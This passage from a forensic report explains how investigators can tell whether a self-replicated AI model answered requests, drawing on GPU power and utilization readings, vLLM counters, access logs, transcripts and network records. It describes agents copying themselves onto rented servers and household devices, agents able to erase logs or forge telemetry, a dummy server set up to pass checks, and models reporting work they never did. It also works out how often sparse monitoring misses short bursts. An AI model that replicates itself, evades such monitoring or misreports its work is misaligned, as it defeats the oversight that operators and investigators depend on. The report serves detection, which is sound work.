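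Prefill is often too short to appear as a separate peak. With Qwen2.5-32B on one A100, Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured 46 milliseconds for a 64-token prompt and 1.24 seconds for a 4,096-token prompt. They also give a rate of 0.0312 milliseconds per token for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but that rate is unreliable for estimating how long a new prompt takes, because it would require over 400 trillion operations per second and the A100's maximum is 312 trillion.

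Most of the power readings in LLM-PowerTrace are smoothed, which flattens short peaks further. In a one-second average, a 0.45-second jump from 121 to 400 watts would peak at about 246 watts.

### Utilization, tensor cores and memory

GPU utilization should be close to 100% during both prefill and decode, because some kernel is running nearly all the time. With one user on a fast GPU, it may be lower during decode, when the GPU waits for the CPU to launch the next operation. Utilization can show that the GPU was working, but it doesn't help distinguish prefill from decode.

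Tensor-core and DRAM activity distinguish prefill from decode better. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B, which hold most of the model's weights, did about 95 arithmetic operations for each byte fetched from the GPU's DRAM in prefill and about 8 in decode. High tensor-core activity with moderate DRAM activity therefore suggests prefill, and the reverse suggests decode.

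The contrast weakens when a server decodes for many users at once, because the GPU then does more arithmetic with each weight it fetches. Ordinary decode can therefore produce readings that look like heavy computation. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues increased the number of requests to a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, SM utilization in its feed-forward layers during decode rose from 41.7% to 76.5%. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 72%, for the matrix multiplications of Qwen3-14B when it decoded 32 requests together on an H100. Much of that activity was padding, because only half of each matrix block held real tokens.

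Prefill can also look idle. Many servers keep the KV cache of recent prompts, so if a new prompt starts with the same text, the model only has to process the rest. *Dissecting GPU Utilization* measured the same matrix multiplication at about 97% with a new prompt and 9% when most of the prompt was already in the cache. This matters particularly for copied agents, because an agent program usually resends the whole conversation at every step with a little new text at the end. After the first step, there may be no strong prefill burst.

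### PCIe traffic

Answering a request moves far less data over the PCIe link than loading does. A thousand-token prompt takes a few kilobytes. Wang, Singh and colleagues logged PCIe traffic on the H100 and H200 but don't report the values, so traffic during decode has to be calculated. Even with a generous allowance of 1 MB per pass, a model that makes 225 passes per second would move about 0.2 GB per second, compared with an average of about 5 GB per second during Vadari's load of Qwen2.5-7B.

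When a model is split over several GPUs, processing a prompt can look like loading a model in the readings. The usual method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer between the GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results, normally twice per layer. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and represents each token between them as 5,120 two-byte numbers, which comes to about 1.3 MB per token, or over 5 GB for a 4,000-token prompt. If the GPUs have no direct link, this traffic crosses PCIe within a second or so. Memory use would distinguish a prompt from a load in most cases, because it rises during a load and stays level during a prompt.

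Decode in a split model produces much less traffic, about 26 MB per second at 20 tokens per second. Communication still took more than 60% of the decode time in a chat task when Wang, Xiao and colleagues split Qwen2.5-32B across four A100s.

### Several requests at once

A server that handles one request at a time produces a clear sequence of prefill, decode and idle. But most servers start new requests before earlier ones finish. vLLM, for example, adds new requests to the batch it is already processing, and it can split a long prompt into pieces and process them alongside other users' decode steps. The GPU may be doing prefill for one user and decode for thirty others at the same time.

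Wilkins and colleagues tried to reproduce the measured power of Llama-3.1-70B on A100s. A simple power model with a fixed level for each phase got the total energy wrong by about 14% and missed the levels in between. Their own model, which tracks the number of active requests and uses 8 to 12 power levels depending on the setup, had an error of about 6%. The number of active requests is thus a better guide to power than the phase until the GPU reaches its limit, after which extra requests only increase waiting time.

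The reverse inference, from power to requests, is less certain. A few requests with long texts can draw as much power as many short ones. Energy is no better a measure of how much a model wrote. Averaged over six Qwen3 models and three GPU types, Wang, Singh and colleagues found that a token took 3.9 joules with one request at a time and 0.088 joules with 256 at once. A thousand joules could therefore have produced about 250 tokens or more than 11,000.

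Prompt length complicates the conversion further. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens and kept the answer at 256 tokens, the energy stayed near 440 joules. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that on H100s the energy per token for Llama 3 70B roughly tripled as prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The difference is less surprising given the second test's much longer prompts and larger model. It is even less surprising if that server was also combining requests, because batching greatly reduces the energy per decoded token but saves little on prefill.

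A busy server is easy to detect. With up to one request every two seconds, the H200s in LLM-PowerTrace fell back to nearly idle power between requests. At eight requests per second, a single GPU running Qwen3-8B or 14B stayed above 570 watts at least 95% of the time, which even sparse monitoring would record. A copy with a single occasional user is much harder to detect, and investigators should expect that kind of use soon after an agent has copied a model.

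### One short answer, worked out

Suppose a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on an H100 receives a short question and writes a 100-token answer, about 75 words, while nobody else is using it. The figures below are calculated, not measured.

The model took up 14.9 GB in Vadari's tests. The GPU has to read roughly this amount for every token, and the version of the H100 in LLM-PowerTrace can read at most 3.35 TB per second from its memory:

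time per token ≥ 14.9 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 4.45 ms

time for 100 tokens ≥ 0.45 s

data read for 100 tokens ≈ 1.5 TB

The KV cache adds almost nothing to the data read for such a short text. Loading the model wrote the weights once, so generating the answer reads a hundred times as much data. At full speed, those reads take less than half a second.

Actual decoding is slower than this limit. Qwen2.5-32B has about 64 GB of weights, which an A100 could read in 31 milliseconds, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured 45 milliseconds per token with one request at a time. At the same ratio, the 100-token answer on the H100 would take about 0.65 seconds. It could take longer, since Chen found that fast GPUs leave much of their bandwidth unused with a single user.

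The same answer is easier to detect on a GPU with slower memory, because reading the weights takes longer. Reading them a hundred times takes at least 0.73 seconds on an A100 and 1.7 seconds on an L40S, whose memory is about a quarter as fast as the H100's.

### Models that read less

Mixture-of-experts models read only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters. In 16-bit precision, loading the model moves 61 GB, but generating a token reads only 6.6 GB. A 100-token answer would read about 11 times as much data as loading moved, compared with 100 times for a dense model. Generating that answer could take as little as 0.2 seconds on the H100.

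The measured advantage is smaller than you would expect from these numbers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B decoded only 2.39 times as fast as the dense Qwen2.5-32B, although it uses about a tenth as many weights per token. Choosing the sub-networks, together with related work, took 19 to 28% of its decode time. In LLM-PowerTrace, Qwen3-30B-A3B drew 458 watts on average with 32 requests at once, against 516 for Qwen3-32B. Its power also fluctuates more from moment to moment. Wilkins and colleagues could not reproduce the timing of these fluctuations for two similar OpenAI models, even when they knew the number of active requests.

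Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. With 8-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B reads about half as much data per token, so the minimum time for the answer falls to about 0.22 seconds. With 4-bit weights, it falls to about 0.11 seconds. The ratio of data read to data loaded stays at a hundred, because the file shrinks too.

Again, the actual gain is smaller. When Wang, Singh and colleagues served Qwen3-14B to 32 users on an H100, a round of requests took 6.9 seconds with 16-bit weights, 4.8 with 8-bit and 4.6 with 4-bit. Power fell from 554 watts to 532 and 498, respectively. Niu and colleagues found that 8-bit weights cut the energy per token of Llama 3.1 405B by about 30%, which matches the median saving in LLM-PowerTrace. Quantization can also raise power. Quantized models drew up to 15% more on the A100, which has no tensor cores for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

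Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the main model. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, a 100-token answer needs about 33 passes. Those passes would take at least 0.15 seconds in total, and running the helper would add to that. Each pass handles several tokens, so tensor activity should be somewhat higher than in ordinary decode. Wang, Singh and colleagues leave measurements of this method to future work.

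A copied model may well use one or more of these methods, since they let a larger model run on a smaller machine. If an investigator expects a short answer to produce half a second of activity, the actual burst could have lasted only an eighth of a second.

### What sparse monitoring misses

Suppose a monitoring system stores GPU utilization every 30 seconds and each reading covers the last second. A reading shows some activity if its one-second window overlaps any part of the 0.45-second answer. The window must therefore end within 1.45 seconds after the answer begins, and the chance of that is 1.45 ÷ 30, or about 5%. On a GPU whose utilization reading covers only a sixth of a second, the chance is about 2%.

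The table extends the calculation to other answer lengths, at the highest possible decode speed and an assumed 400 watts. The last column gives the energy each answer uses beyond the GPU's idle consumption.

| Length of answer | Shortest time | Chance that a reading overlaps it | Highest utilization a reading could show | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.04 s | 3.5% | 4% | 12 J |
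| 100 tokens | 0.45 s | 4.8% | 45% | 125 J |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.5 s | 18% | 100% | 1,240 J |
| 5,000 tokens | 22 s | 77% | 100% | 6,200 J |

Real answers take longer, so the true chances of an overlap are a little better. But a reading that overlaps the 10-token answer would show 4% at most, which many people would dismiss as background.

Repeated use is easier to detect. If the copy gives 14 100-token answers at times unrelated to the polling, the chance that at least one reading overlaps with an answer is about 50%. With 60 answers, the chance is about 95%. A log full of zeroes is therefore good evidence against hundreds of answers but compatible with a dozen. The calculation fails if requests follow a timetable, because the answers to a program that sends a question at the start of every minute could overlap with the readings every time or never.

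Even with sparse polling, at least one reading always falls within an answer that takes 29 seconds or more to generate. An H100 generates about 6,500 tokens in that time at top speed, and fewer in practice. A model that writes out its reasoning can produce that many on a single hard question. An agent setting up another copy of itself could easily write as many over many steps, though with pauses while its commands run.

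DRAM activity is a better reading if the stored value is an average over the whole 30 seconds. Reading 1.5 TB in that time uses about 1.5% of the H100's memory bandwidth, so the average would be around 0.015, whether the answer took half a second or a full second. Loading the weights would add only about 0.00015. A log rounded to two decimal places would still show the answer but not the load.

### The energy counter

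A cumulative energy counter can also show that the model generated an answer between two readings. The H100 draws 121 watts with a model loaded and idle. Assuming it draws 400 watts while answering, a 0.45-second answer uses about 125 joules more than idling would. Over a 30-second interval, the idle GPU would use about 3,600 joules, so the answer raises the total by about 3%, or an average of about 4 watts.

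The assumed 400 watts is plausible but uncertain. Wang, Singh and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts power from the GPU, the size of the model, the number of active requests and the length of the texts. For a model of this size on an H100 with one request, it gives about 345 watts for a 50-token prompt with a 100-token answer, and about 435 watts for texts several times as long. At 345 watts, the answer adds 100 joules instead of 125. Measurements by Wang, Xiao and colleagues on an A100 imply about 165 joules above idle for 100 tokens.

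To see 125 joules, an investigator first needs a counter with fine enough resolution. NVML gives the total in millijoules, but that unit doesn't show how often the total updates or how large the steps are. Wang, Singh and colleagues logged this counter without reporting either. An investigator can find out by reading the counter rapidly on an idle GPU of the same type. If it updates ten times a second, each step is about 12 joules at idle, which is small enough. If it updates only once a second, each step is about as large as the 125 joules the investigator is looking for. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) read the equivalent counter on AMD's MI300X every one or two milliseconds for *Minos*, and the results were so noisy that they had to smooth them. Noise on that scale should matter much less over 30 seconds.

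Irregular polling is probably the bigger problem. If one reading comes a second late, the interval includes an extra second of idle power, or 121 joules, which is almost exactly what generating the answer would add. The investigator has to divide the energy by the actual time between readings, and timestamps recorded only to the second are too coarse for this.

The comparison also needs a baseline from the same GPU in the same settings. In LLM-PowerTrace, one H100 with a locked clock drew 78 watts with a model loaded, while others drew 126. Over 30 seconds, that difference comes to more than 1,400 joules. Intervals from the same GPU just before and after the suspected answer are a much better baseline. Idle power on one GPU is steady enough that a 4-watt rise in a single interval should stand out.

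Short answers are harder to detect over longer intervals. In hourly readings, the same 125 joules would be 0.03% of the total, too little to distinguish from ordinary drift. A thousand such answers in a day would add about 1.2% to the day's total.

Even a clear 125-joule rise doesn't show that a request caused it, because the 100-token answer is shorter than either of vLLM's dummy-pass steps at start-up. Wang, Singh and colleagues' traces also show brief power bursts during start-up. The size of a burst therefore can't distinguish a short answer from a server that has just started. A long answer with ten seconds of steady decode would outlast the start-up passes of a small model on an H100, though not necessarily those of a very large one.

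### Telling generation from other GPU work

The calculations so far assume that the GPU runs only the language model. On a shared machine, an investigator would also have to rule out other programs, some of which produce readings very similar to those from token generation.

Jain and colleagues compared 18 types of GPU work, including language models, image generation, graph algorithms and scientific simulations. They sorted the work once by how often the GPU's power reached different levels above half its rated maximum, measured on AMD's MI300X, and once by how heavily each program used the processors and memory, measured on NVIDIA's A100.

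When programs were grouped by power use, language models running large batches of requests were placed with image generation and with simulations of molecules and fluids. Models also changed groups depending on how many requests they handled together. The closest match was between Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model that the researchers added later, and MILC, a particle-physics simulation. They were 0.01 apart on a scale where 0 means the same pattern. Someone with only a summary of power levels could not have told which program was the language model.

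This result doesn't rule out identification from better data. Jain and colleagues wanted to predict how programs respond to a lower clock speed, and a physics simulation with the same power pattern is a useful stand-in for that. Their average errors of 4% for power and 3% for speed are for those predictions. The power grouping ignores the order of the readings. A sequence of short prefill peaks, each followed by a long plateau, might be recognizable even if the overall mix of power levels isn't.

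Classifiers that use the order of readings exist, but for other tasks. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained one on NVML readings taken once a second. It separated ordinary training runs from everything else with about 98% accuracy, but "everything else" includes both idle GPUs and GPUs answering requests.

WAVE (Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy, according to Rahman and Tajdari. It uses 24 measurements of each kernel from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for finding slow spots in GPU programs. Collecting them adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-second answer would take 13 to 54 seconds. That is too slow to leave the tool running on a working server, and it can't recover measurements of a program that has already finished.

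An investigator could use a tool like WAVE on a copy that is still running to check that it is a language model and roughly what kind. The tool would be less helpful for deciding whether anyone had sent the copy a question, because a classifier that recognizes inference would probably label vLLM's dummy passes as inference too.

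## Records that show a request arrived and was answered

GPU readings can show that a model computed something at 2:32 p.m., but not who supplied the input. To find that out, an investigator needs records from the server that received the request, the agent or person who sent it, or the network between them.

### vLLM's counters

vLLM keeps running totals of its work and publishes them at the address /metrics on the server. vLLM's *Metrics*, a page of the program's documentation, lists totals for prompt tokens processed (vllm:prompt_tokens_total), tokens generated (vllm:generation_tokens_total) and requests finished (vllm:request_success_total). It also gives sample output from a server running Llama 3.1 8B, which includes these figures:

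| What vLLM counted | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 27,453 |
| Requests that ended because the model stopped by itself | 1 |
| Requests that ended at the length limit | 131 |
| Requests aborted | 0 |
| Requests still running | 8 |
| Requests that had produced a first token | 140 |

The figures agree, since 132 finished requests and 8 running ones make 140. The requests had produced an average of about 196 tokens each. Nearly all reached the length limit, which is more typical of an automated speed test than of people asking questions. An investigator who found these totals on a copied model would know that it had completed 132 answers, which no GPU reading could establish.

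A token counter above zero is much stronger evidence of a request than a burst of power use, because any program on the GPU can raise power use. vLLM runs the model in one process and handles client requests in another, and it calculates the token counts from the output that the model process returns to the client-facing one. The dummy passes at start-up produce no output for a client, so they should leave the counters at zero. An investigator can confirm this by starting the same version of vLLM on another machine and reading its counters before sending any requests.

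The totals don't show who sent the requests or what they were about, and a one-token test raises them as a real task does. Red Hat's *AI Inference metrics* defines the request counter as the number of successfully processed requests, but vLLM's sample has a separate line under the same name for aborted ones, so an investigator should check why the requests ended. If someone used the copy only to score texts, most of the tokens would be counted as prompt tokens and very few as generated tokens.

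Infrequent readings are much less of a problem for running totals than for GPU utilization. Many operators use Prometheus, a program that reads /metrics at regular intervals and stores the values. If it reads them every 30 seconds and the model gives a 100-token answer between readings, the next stored token total is 100 higher. A utilization reading at the same interval would have about a 5% chance of overlapping with that answer on an H100.

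Restarting vLLM normally resets the counters to zero. If Prometheus stored earlier values, only requests between its last stored reading and the restart are missing. Otherwise, the counters cover only the current run of the server. The /metrics page usually includes the process's start time, so the investigator can see what period a zero covers, but vLLM omits the start time if the operator runs several client-facing processes.

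Prometheus is unlikely to be monitoring a server that an agent has just set up on someone else's machine, so the investigator should read /metrics before stopping the server. They should also do this before asking the copy a test question, because the question would add to the totals.

vLLM also writes a summary to its log every 5 seconds, with the average number of prompt tokens and generated tokens per second since the last one. A 100-token answer would appear as 20 tokens per second in one summary, or as smaller figures in two. If someone saved the log to a file, these lines survive a restart.

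Two other counters may help distinguish a few tests from an agent at work. They record how many prompt tokens vLLM looked up in its cache of earlier prompts and how many it found there. vLLM would find most of the tokens that an agent program resends at each step, but far fewer from short, unrelated questions. A high share of tokens found in the cache is only a hint of an agent, because a speed test that repeats one prompt would also produce it.

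### Access logs and health checks

vLLM's web software normally logs a line for each message it receives, with the sender's address, the address requested and a status code. A successful POST to /v1/completions or /v1/chat/completions is good evidence that someone sent a prompt and the server accepted it. In many versions, the line has no timestamp, so the investigator has to date it from the lines around it. When the server streams a reply, it sends the status code before the text, so a code of 200 ("OK") doesn't prove that the answer was complete.

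The /metrics page also counts messages by address. Another sample in vLLM's documentation shows 201 successful POSTs to /v1/completions. Because health checks go to a different address, the investigator can separate them from prompts even without the access log.

A successful health check is weak evidence that a model answered anything. It shows that some program replied at the address checked and, at best, that the server was ready. In one of Pan and colleagues' trials, an agent started a dummy server that could presumably have passed a simple check without running a model.

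llama.cpp's server can publish token totals similar to vLLM's, but only if someone launched it with the --metrics option. Ollama includes prompt and output token counts in its replies, so the program that sent the request may have saved them even if the server didn't.

### What a forensic study recovered

The counters contain no text, but some programs for running models locally save the conversation. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop application with a chat window. Murtuza installed each program on clean Windows 11 and Ubuntu virtual machines and gave it ten scripted prompts, some containing unique keywords that would be easy to search for. After a normal shutdown, Murtuza searched the disk for the conversations.

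| Program and how the prompt reached it | Prompts on disk | Replies on disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, chat window | All | All |
| Ollama, typed after the "ollama run" command | All | None in the history file |
| Ollama, sent by another program | None in the history file | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, included in the launch command | All, in the shell history | None in the shell history |
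| llama.cpp, typed in interactive mode | None | None |

The shell history is the list of commands that someone typed in a terminal. The results were the same on both operating systems.

The full recovery for Ollama is only partly reassuring, because agents often send prompts from scripts instead of typing them after "ollama run". Ollama's server log can still show when a model loaded and when requests arrived. Murtuza found that the log may also contain the full text of prompts and replies, but only if debug logging was on.

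LM Studio keeps better records of scripted use. Its server logs, sorted into folders by month, list the time of each request, the address requested and, for requests from other devices, the sender's address. According to Murtuza, a separate folder records every request that reaches the model, including scripted ones, which don't appear in the chat files. The files in this folder can exceed 500 MB with heavy use.

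When llama.cpp runs in interactive mode, the prompt and the output may exist only in main memory. Murtuza recommends capturing the memory of the live machine, because the text is lost when the process ends. Shutting the machine down first could destroy the only copy of the conversation, although a swap file may preserve fragments if the operating system moved parts of memory to disk.

Murtuza also used strace on Linux and Process Monitor on Windows, which trace the files that programs read and write. With such a trace, an investigator could see that an inference program had opened a particular weight file, but only if someone had started the tracing beforehand.

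The study used a single script of prompts, typical workstations and software versions from August 2025. It didn't cover vLLM or rented servers, which Air and colleagues' agents used for their copies. The file locations it lists are a good starting point for a desktop PC but may differ in newer versions.

### The agent's transcript

Air and colleagues gave their agents a route to administrator rights on the second machine. An agent with those rights can change or delete any log there, so an investigator should check logs from a machine the agent controlled against records kept elsewhere. The best such record is often the transcript of the agent that made the copy, which lists the commands the agent issued and the output they returned.

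A transcript is direct evidence of an answered request if it contains both the command that sent the copy a test question and the text that came back. It also preserves the content of the exchange. The agent's own summary is much weaker evidence than the returned text, because the AI Security Institute has caught models reporting work they never did.

The investigator also has to check which machine replied. When Qwen agents copied themselves, the first machine was already serving the same model with vLLM. If an agent had sent its test question there by mistake, the original model would have given a normal answer. The address in the command usually shows which machine replied, as long as the investigator also knows where the agent ran the command, because "localhost" means the second machine only if the agent was logged in there.

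Who holds the transcript depends on the agent. Models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, so every command and result passes through the developer's systems, out of reach of anyone who controls the second machine. An agent that runs on open weights may leave its only transcript on the machine it started from. A copy that works as an agent creates its own transcript, probably on the machine the investigator is examining.

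Even a company with complete transcripts can miss the important ones. Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents involving Claude on July 30, 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent helped with the search and missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A search that finds no transcript of a test question is therefore only modest evidence that nobody sent one.

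### Network records

Routers and cloud providers often keep flow records, which list the two addresses in each connection, its start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way, but not the content.

Copying a large model shows up clearly in flow records. Most of Air and colleagues' agents installed about 119 GB of weights, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes from start to finish, so the transfer must have averaged at least 33 MB per second. That traffic shows only that files arrived, and it isn't necessarily suspicious, because people who work with AI models routinely move files of this size. The agents used several methods, including two standard copying tools, an archive sent over SSH (an encrypted remote login) and a download from Hugging Face, so an investigator can't look for just one.

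Unlike loading weights, answering a request involves a small incoming message and a longer reply sent back in pieces. The text of a 100-token answer is about half a kilobyte. A server that streams it usually wraps each token in a few hundred bytes of formatting, so the reply comes to tens of kilobytes over half a second or more. Flow records show only the totals for the connection. A full packet capture would also show the regular spacing between pieces, but few networks keep one.

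Many other services send small requests and receive longer replies, so this pattern is convincing only alongside other evidence. The connection should go to the port where the inference server was listening, at a time when the server was ready. If the server's token counter or GPU power also rose at that moment, by far the most likely explanation is that the model answered a request.

The absence of such traffic is weaker evidence. If an agent logs in to the second machine over SSH and sends its test question from there, the request never crosses the network. The flow records then contain only the SSH session, where a short answer looks much like any other command output.

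### Work the copy went on to do

Sometimes the best evidence is on another machine. In Air and colleagues' three-continent chain of copies, each machine that a copy broke into could have logged the attack on its web application, a login from the copy's address and the arrival of the weights. Those logs would survive even if someone erased the machine the copy ran on.

These records show that the copy answered requests, but only if the copy, rather than a different model, was directing the work. In most of the study's other runs, the experimenters launched the agent on each new machine themselves. That matters little here, because the copied model still had to answer that agent's requests.

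In Anthropic's network test, for example, GLM-5.2 directed the agent from a separate server. The agent spread between the emulated devices through a debugging port that required no password, according to Tom's Hardware. An investigator who saw one device connect to the next might attribute the connection to the Llama model installed on the first device, even though that model could have been idle. Repeated connections to the GLM-5.2 server would point to GLM-5.2 instead, as would a token counter at zero on the first device.

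An agent can also run without local weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's warning about replicators that steal credentials and use them to pay a commercial AI provider for answers. The provider's request logs would then be the main evidence, since the compromised machine might never have held a model.

### Which process and which model

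A record of an answered request is useful only if the investigator can tie it to the copy in question. On a running Linux machine, that usually takes four steps:

1. Find which process is listening on the port that received the request.
2. Read that process's start time and launch command, which normally includes the path or name of the model.
3. Match the process to the GPU's process list.
4. Calculate a hash of the weight files at that path and compare it with a hash of the original model's files. A hash is a short code that in practice is different for every file.

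The third step can go wrong with vLLM because one process uses the GPU and another listens for requests. The two have different process IDs, but the operating system's record of which process started which will usually link them. If the server runs in a container, each process may also have different IDs inside and outside the container.

vLLM attaches a model name to every counter, but whoever launches the server can choose that name, so it doesn't prove which weights are in use. A matching hash is much better. It is still worth checking that nobody changed the files after the server started, since the server may have loaded an earlier version.

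A copied model can have different hashes from the original, because converting it to another file format or storing its weights in fewer bits changes every hash but leaves it recognizably the same model. llama.cpp uses a format called GGUF, and Murtuza notes that these files list the model's architecture, number of parameters and precision. An investigator can find models in unusual folders by searching the whole disk for the marker at the start of each GGUF file. Ollama stores a list of hashes for each model it downloads, so the investigator can check the files against that list and then against the published model.

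Standard folders and file names are of limited help when an agent did the installation. Air and colleagues found that their copies differed in folder paths, start-up scripts and configuration formats.

Server records can separate the work of two models that share a GPU, which GPU readings can't do. Two vLLM servers have separate ports and counters. If power rises at noon while one server's token total increases by 300 and the other's stays the same, the first server almost certainly caused at least part of the rise. For a process that has already ended, GPU accounting records may still give its ID and running time if an administrator had switched them on.

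### Copies without a data-center GPU

GPU readings may not exist if the copy runs on ordinary hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the hardware in Anthropic's October 2026 experiments included Macs, servers with Intel Xeon processors, a TPU (Google's own AI chip) and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The NVIDIA tools would work on the PC, but not on a Mac or a server without an NVIDIA card.

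It is unclear how soon investigators will encounter such copies outside a laboratory. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability on these tasks by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the historical rate. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms for over twenty years, also expects self-replicating models. Engadget notes that Anthropic's network test used emulated devices and a trivial way in. The test therefore gives little idea of what records a real household device would keep.

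The operating system tracks the total CPU time each process has used. On a machine without a GPU, this total works much like a GPU's energy counter. A process that has used fifty hours of CPU time since Monday has done far more than start up. The total disappears when the process ends, so the investigator should record it before stopping the process.

Disk activity can be more informative here than on a GPU server. llama.cpp normally memory-maps its weights, as vLLM does, and the operating system can drop parts of the file from memory if space runs short. A device with too little memory may have to reread some of the weights from storage for every token. On such a device, heavy reads of the weight file long after start-up are good evidence of forward passes, though they don't show who asked for them.

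Fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, shared a single model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, each box had only 1 to 4 GB of memory, too little for the model. Together they generated 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, a 100-token answer takes over four minutes, compared with about half a second for Qwen2.5-7B on an H100. Monitoring every 30 seconds would record eight or nine readings during the answer. But if the boxes hold different layers and take turns, each one computes for at most a fifteenth of the time, so each would look about 93% idle while the group was answering.

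Traffic between the boxes is a better sign. A model on a single GPU can generate text without using the network, but a model split over 15 devices must pass intermediate results between them for every token. If the boxes compute one after another, a packet capture would show a burst of messages moving between boxes about every two and a half seconds. Those messages contain numbers rather than text. The readable prompt and answer are most likely to be on whichever device accepted the request, so an investigator who has seized only one box may have evidence of computation but no record of what the model was asked.

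The weights' arrival should also be visible in network traffic. TechRadar reports that Anthropic expects replicators to leave a noticeable network signature, with files of several gigabytes arriving on newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines. Several gigabytes sent to a TV box from the internet could be a film, but the same amount sent to it from a smart oven on the same home network would be much harder to explain. Many home routers keep little or no traffic history, so this evidence may exist only if someone was recording at the time.

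The low speed lets an investigator calculate the most text a copy could have generated. Running without a break for a week, the 15 TV boxes could generate about 236,000 tokens, while an H100 running Qwen2.5-7B for one user could generate up to 136 million. If someone claims the boxes wrote a million words in a week, most of those words must have come from another model.

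## From the records to a conclusion, with a worked case

If an investigator has a record of both the request and the reply, and can tie it to the copy, there is little left to argue about. Often all they have is a burst of GPU activity. That burst was an answer to a request only if five things are true:

1. The activity was on the GPU that held the copy.
2. The copy's process caused it.
3. It consisted of forward passes.
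4. It came after start-up.
5. A request from outside the start-up routine triggered it.

Writing the argument like this lets a critic challenge one step at a time. Franqueira and Horsman (2020) describe a similar approach to digital forensics, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for laying out arguments. *Considering ‘technically possible’ alternative meanings for data traces* recommends that examiners routinely ask what else a trace could mean, and the third column here is for that question.

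| Premise | Supporting record | Best innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right GPU | Readings labelled with the machine and GPU, and a process list that places the copy there | The readings come from another GPU in the same machine | The same unique GPU ID in both records |
| Right process | A scheduler record that gives one job sole use of the GPU | Another program was sharing the GPU | Process records from that moment that list no other program |
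| Forward passes | High DRAM activity and power well above idle | The server was moving data, for example reloading its weights | Flat PCIe traffic, and more DRAM activity than a transfer could cause |
| After start-up | A ready message in the server log from before the burst | The server restarted, and the burst was a dummy pass | A complete log with only one ready message |
| Outside request | A rise in the server's token total, or a connection to its port | A health check that makes the model generate a token | A logged prompt, or a reply much longer than one token |

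On a well-run cluster, one set of records can identify both the GPU and the process. Lei and colleagues used timestamps and the scheduler's GPU allocations to match each one-second reading to a job, and discarded readings they couldn't match. Each job had whole GPUs to itself, so no other job could have caused the activity. This works less well for a copy that an agent installed after breaking in. The agent never submitted a job, so the scheduler's records would link the copy's work to whoever had reserved the GPU, or to nobody.

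GPU readings alone are weak evidence that the activity consisted of forward passes. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector works almost as well with five seconds of readings as with 30 seconds, but a log with one reading every 30 seconds has at most one reading in any five-second period.

A sensor outside the computer can do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. They ran each program in a continuous loop, so the result may not hold for a single half-second answer, and the classifier would presumably label dummy passes as inference too.

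Software on the machine reports the telemetry, so whoever controls the machine can invent readings or replay old ones. This objection applies to all five premises, and it is why Gargiulo and Kulp chose an external probe. An agent with administrator rights could in principle forge readings this way, but stopping the monitoring program would be much easier and would leave a gap in the readings. An investigator who suspects forgery should look for a power record from outside the machine. Even a household smart plug may help. Rahman and Tajdari used one to check the power readings of a desktop PC.

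If each of the five premises is 90% certain given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. A direct record of the request avoids most of this uncertainty, because a server sends outside requests to the model only after start-up, and the model can answer them only by running forward passes.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, but its values are based on published measurements. On a Tuesday afternoon, an agent breaks into a rented server with one H100, installs vLLM with default settings and loads a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which takes up about 15 GB. The server's owner stores GPU readings on another machine every 30 seconds. Power, utilization and PCIe traffic are averaged over the second before each reading, while memory and clock speed are measured at the moment of the reading. The table leaves out long stretches when nothing changed.

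| Time | Memory used | Clock | Power | GPU utilization | PCIe received | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 0.0 GB | 345 MHz | 72 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Bare idle |
| 14:00:30 | 0.0 GB | 345 MHz | 72 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Bare idle |
| 14:01:00 | 15.0 GB | 1,980 MHz | 123 W | 3% | 0.7 GB/s | Weights arriving from a slow disk |
| 14:01:30 | 15.0 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Start-up: the CPU is compiling |
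| 14:02:00 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Loaded and idle |
| 14:30:00 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Loaded and idle |
| 15:09:30 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Loaded and idle |
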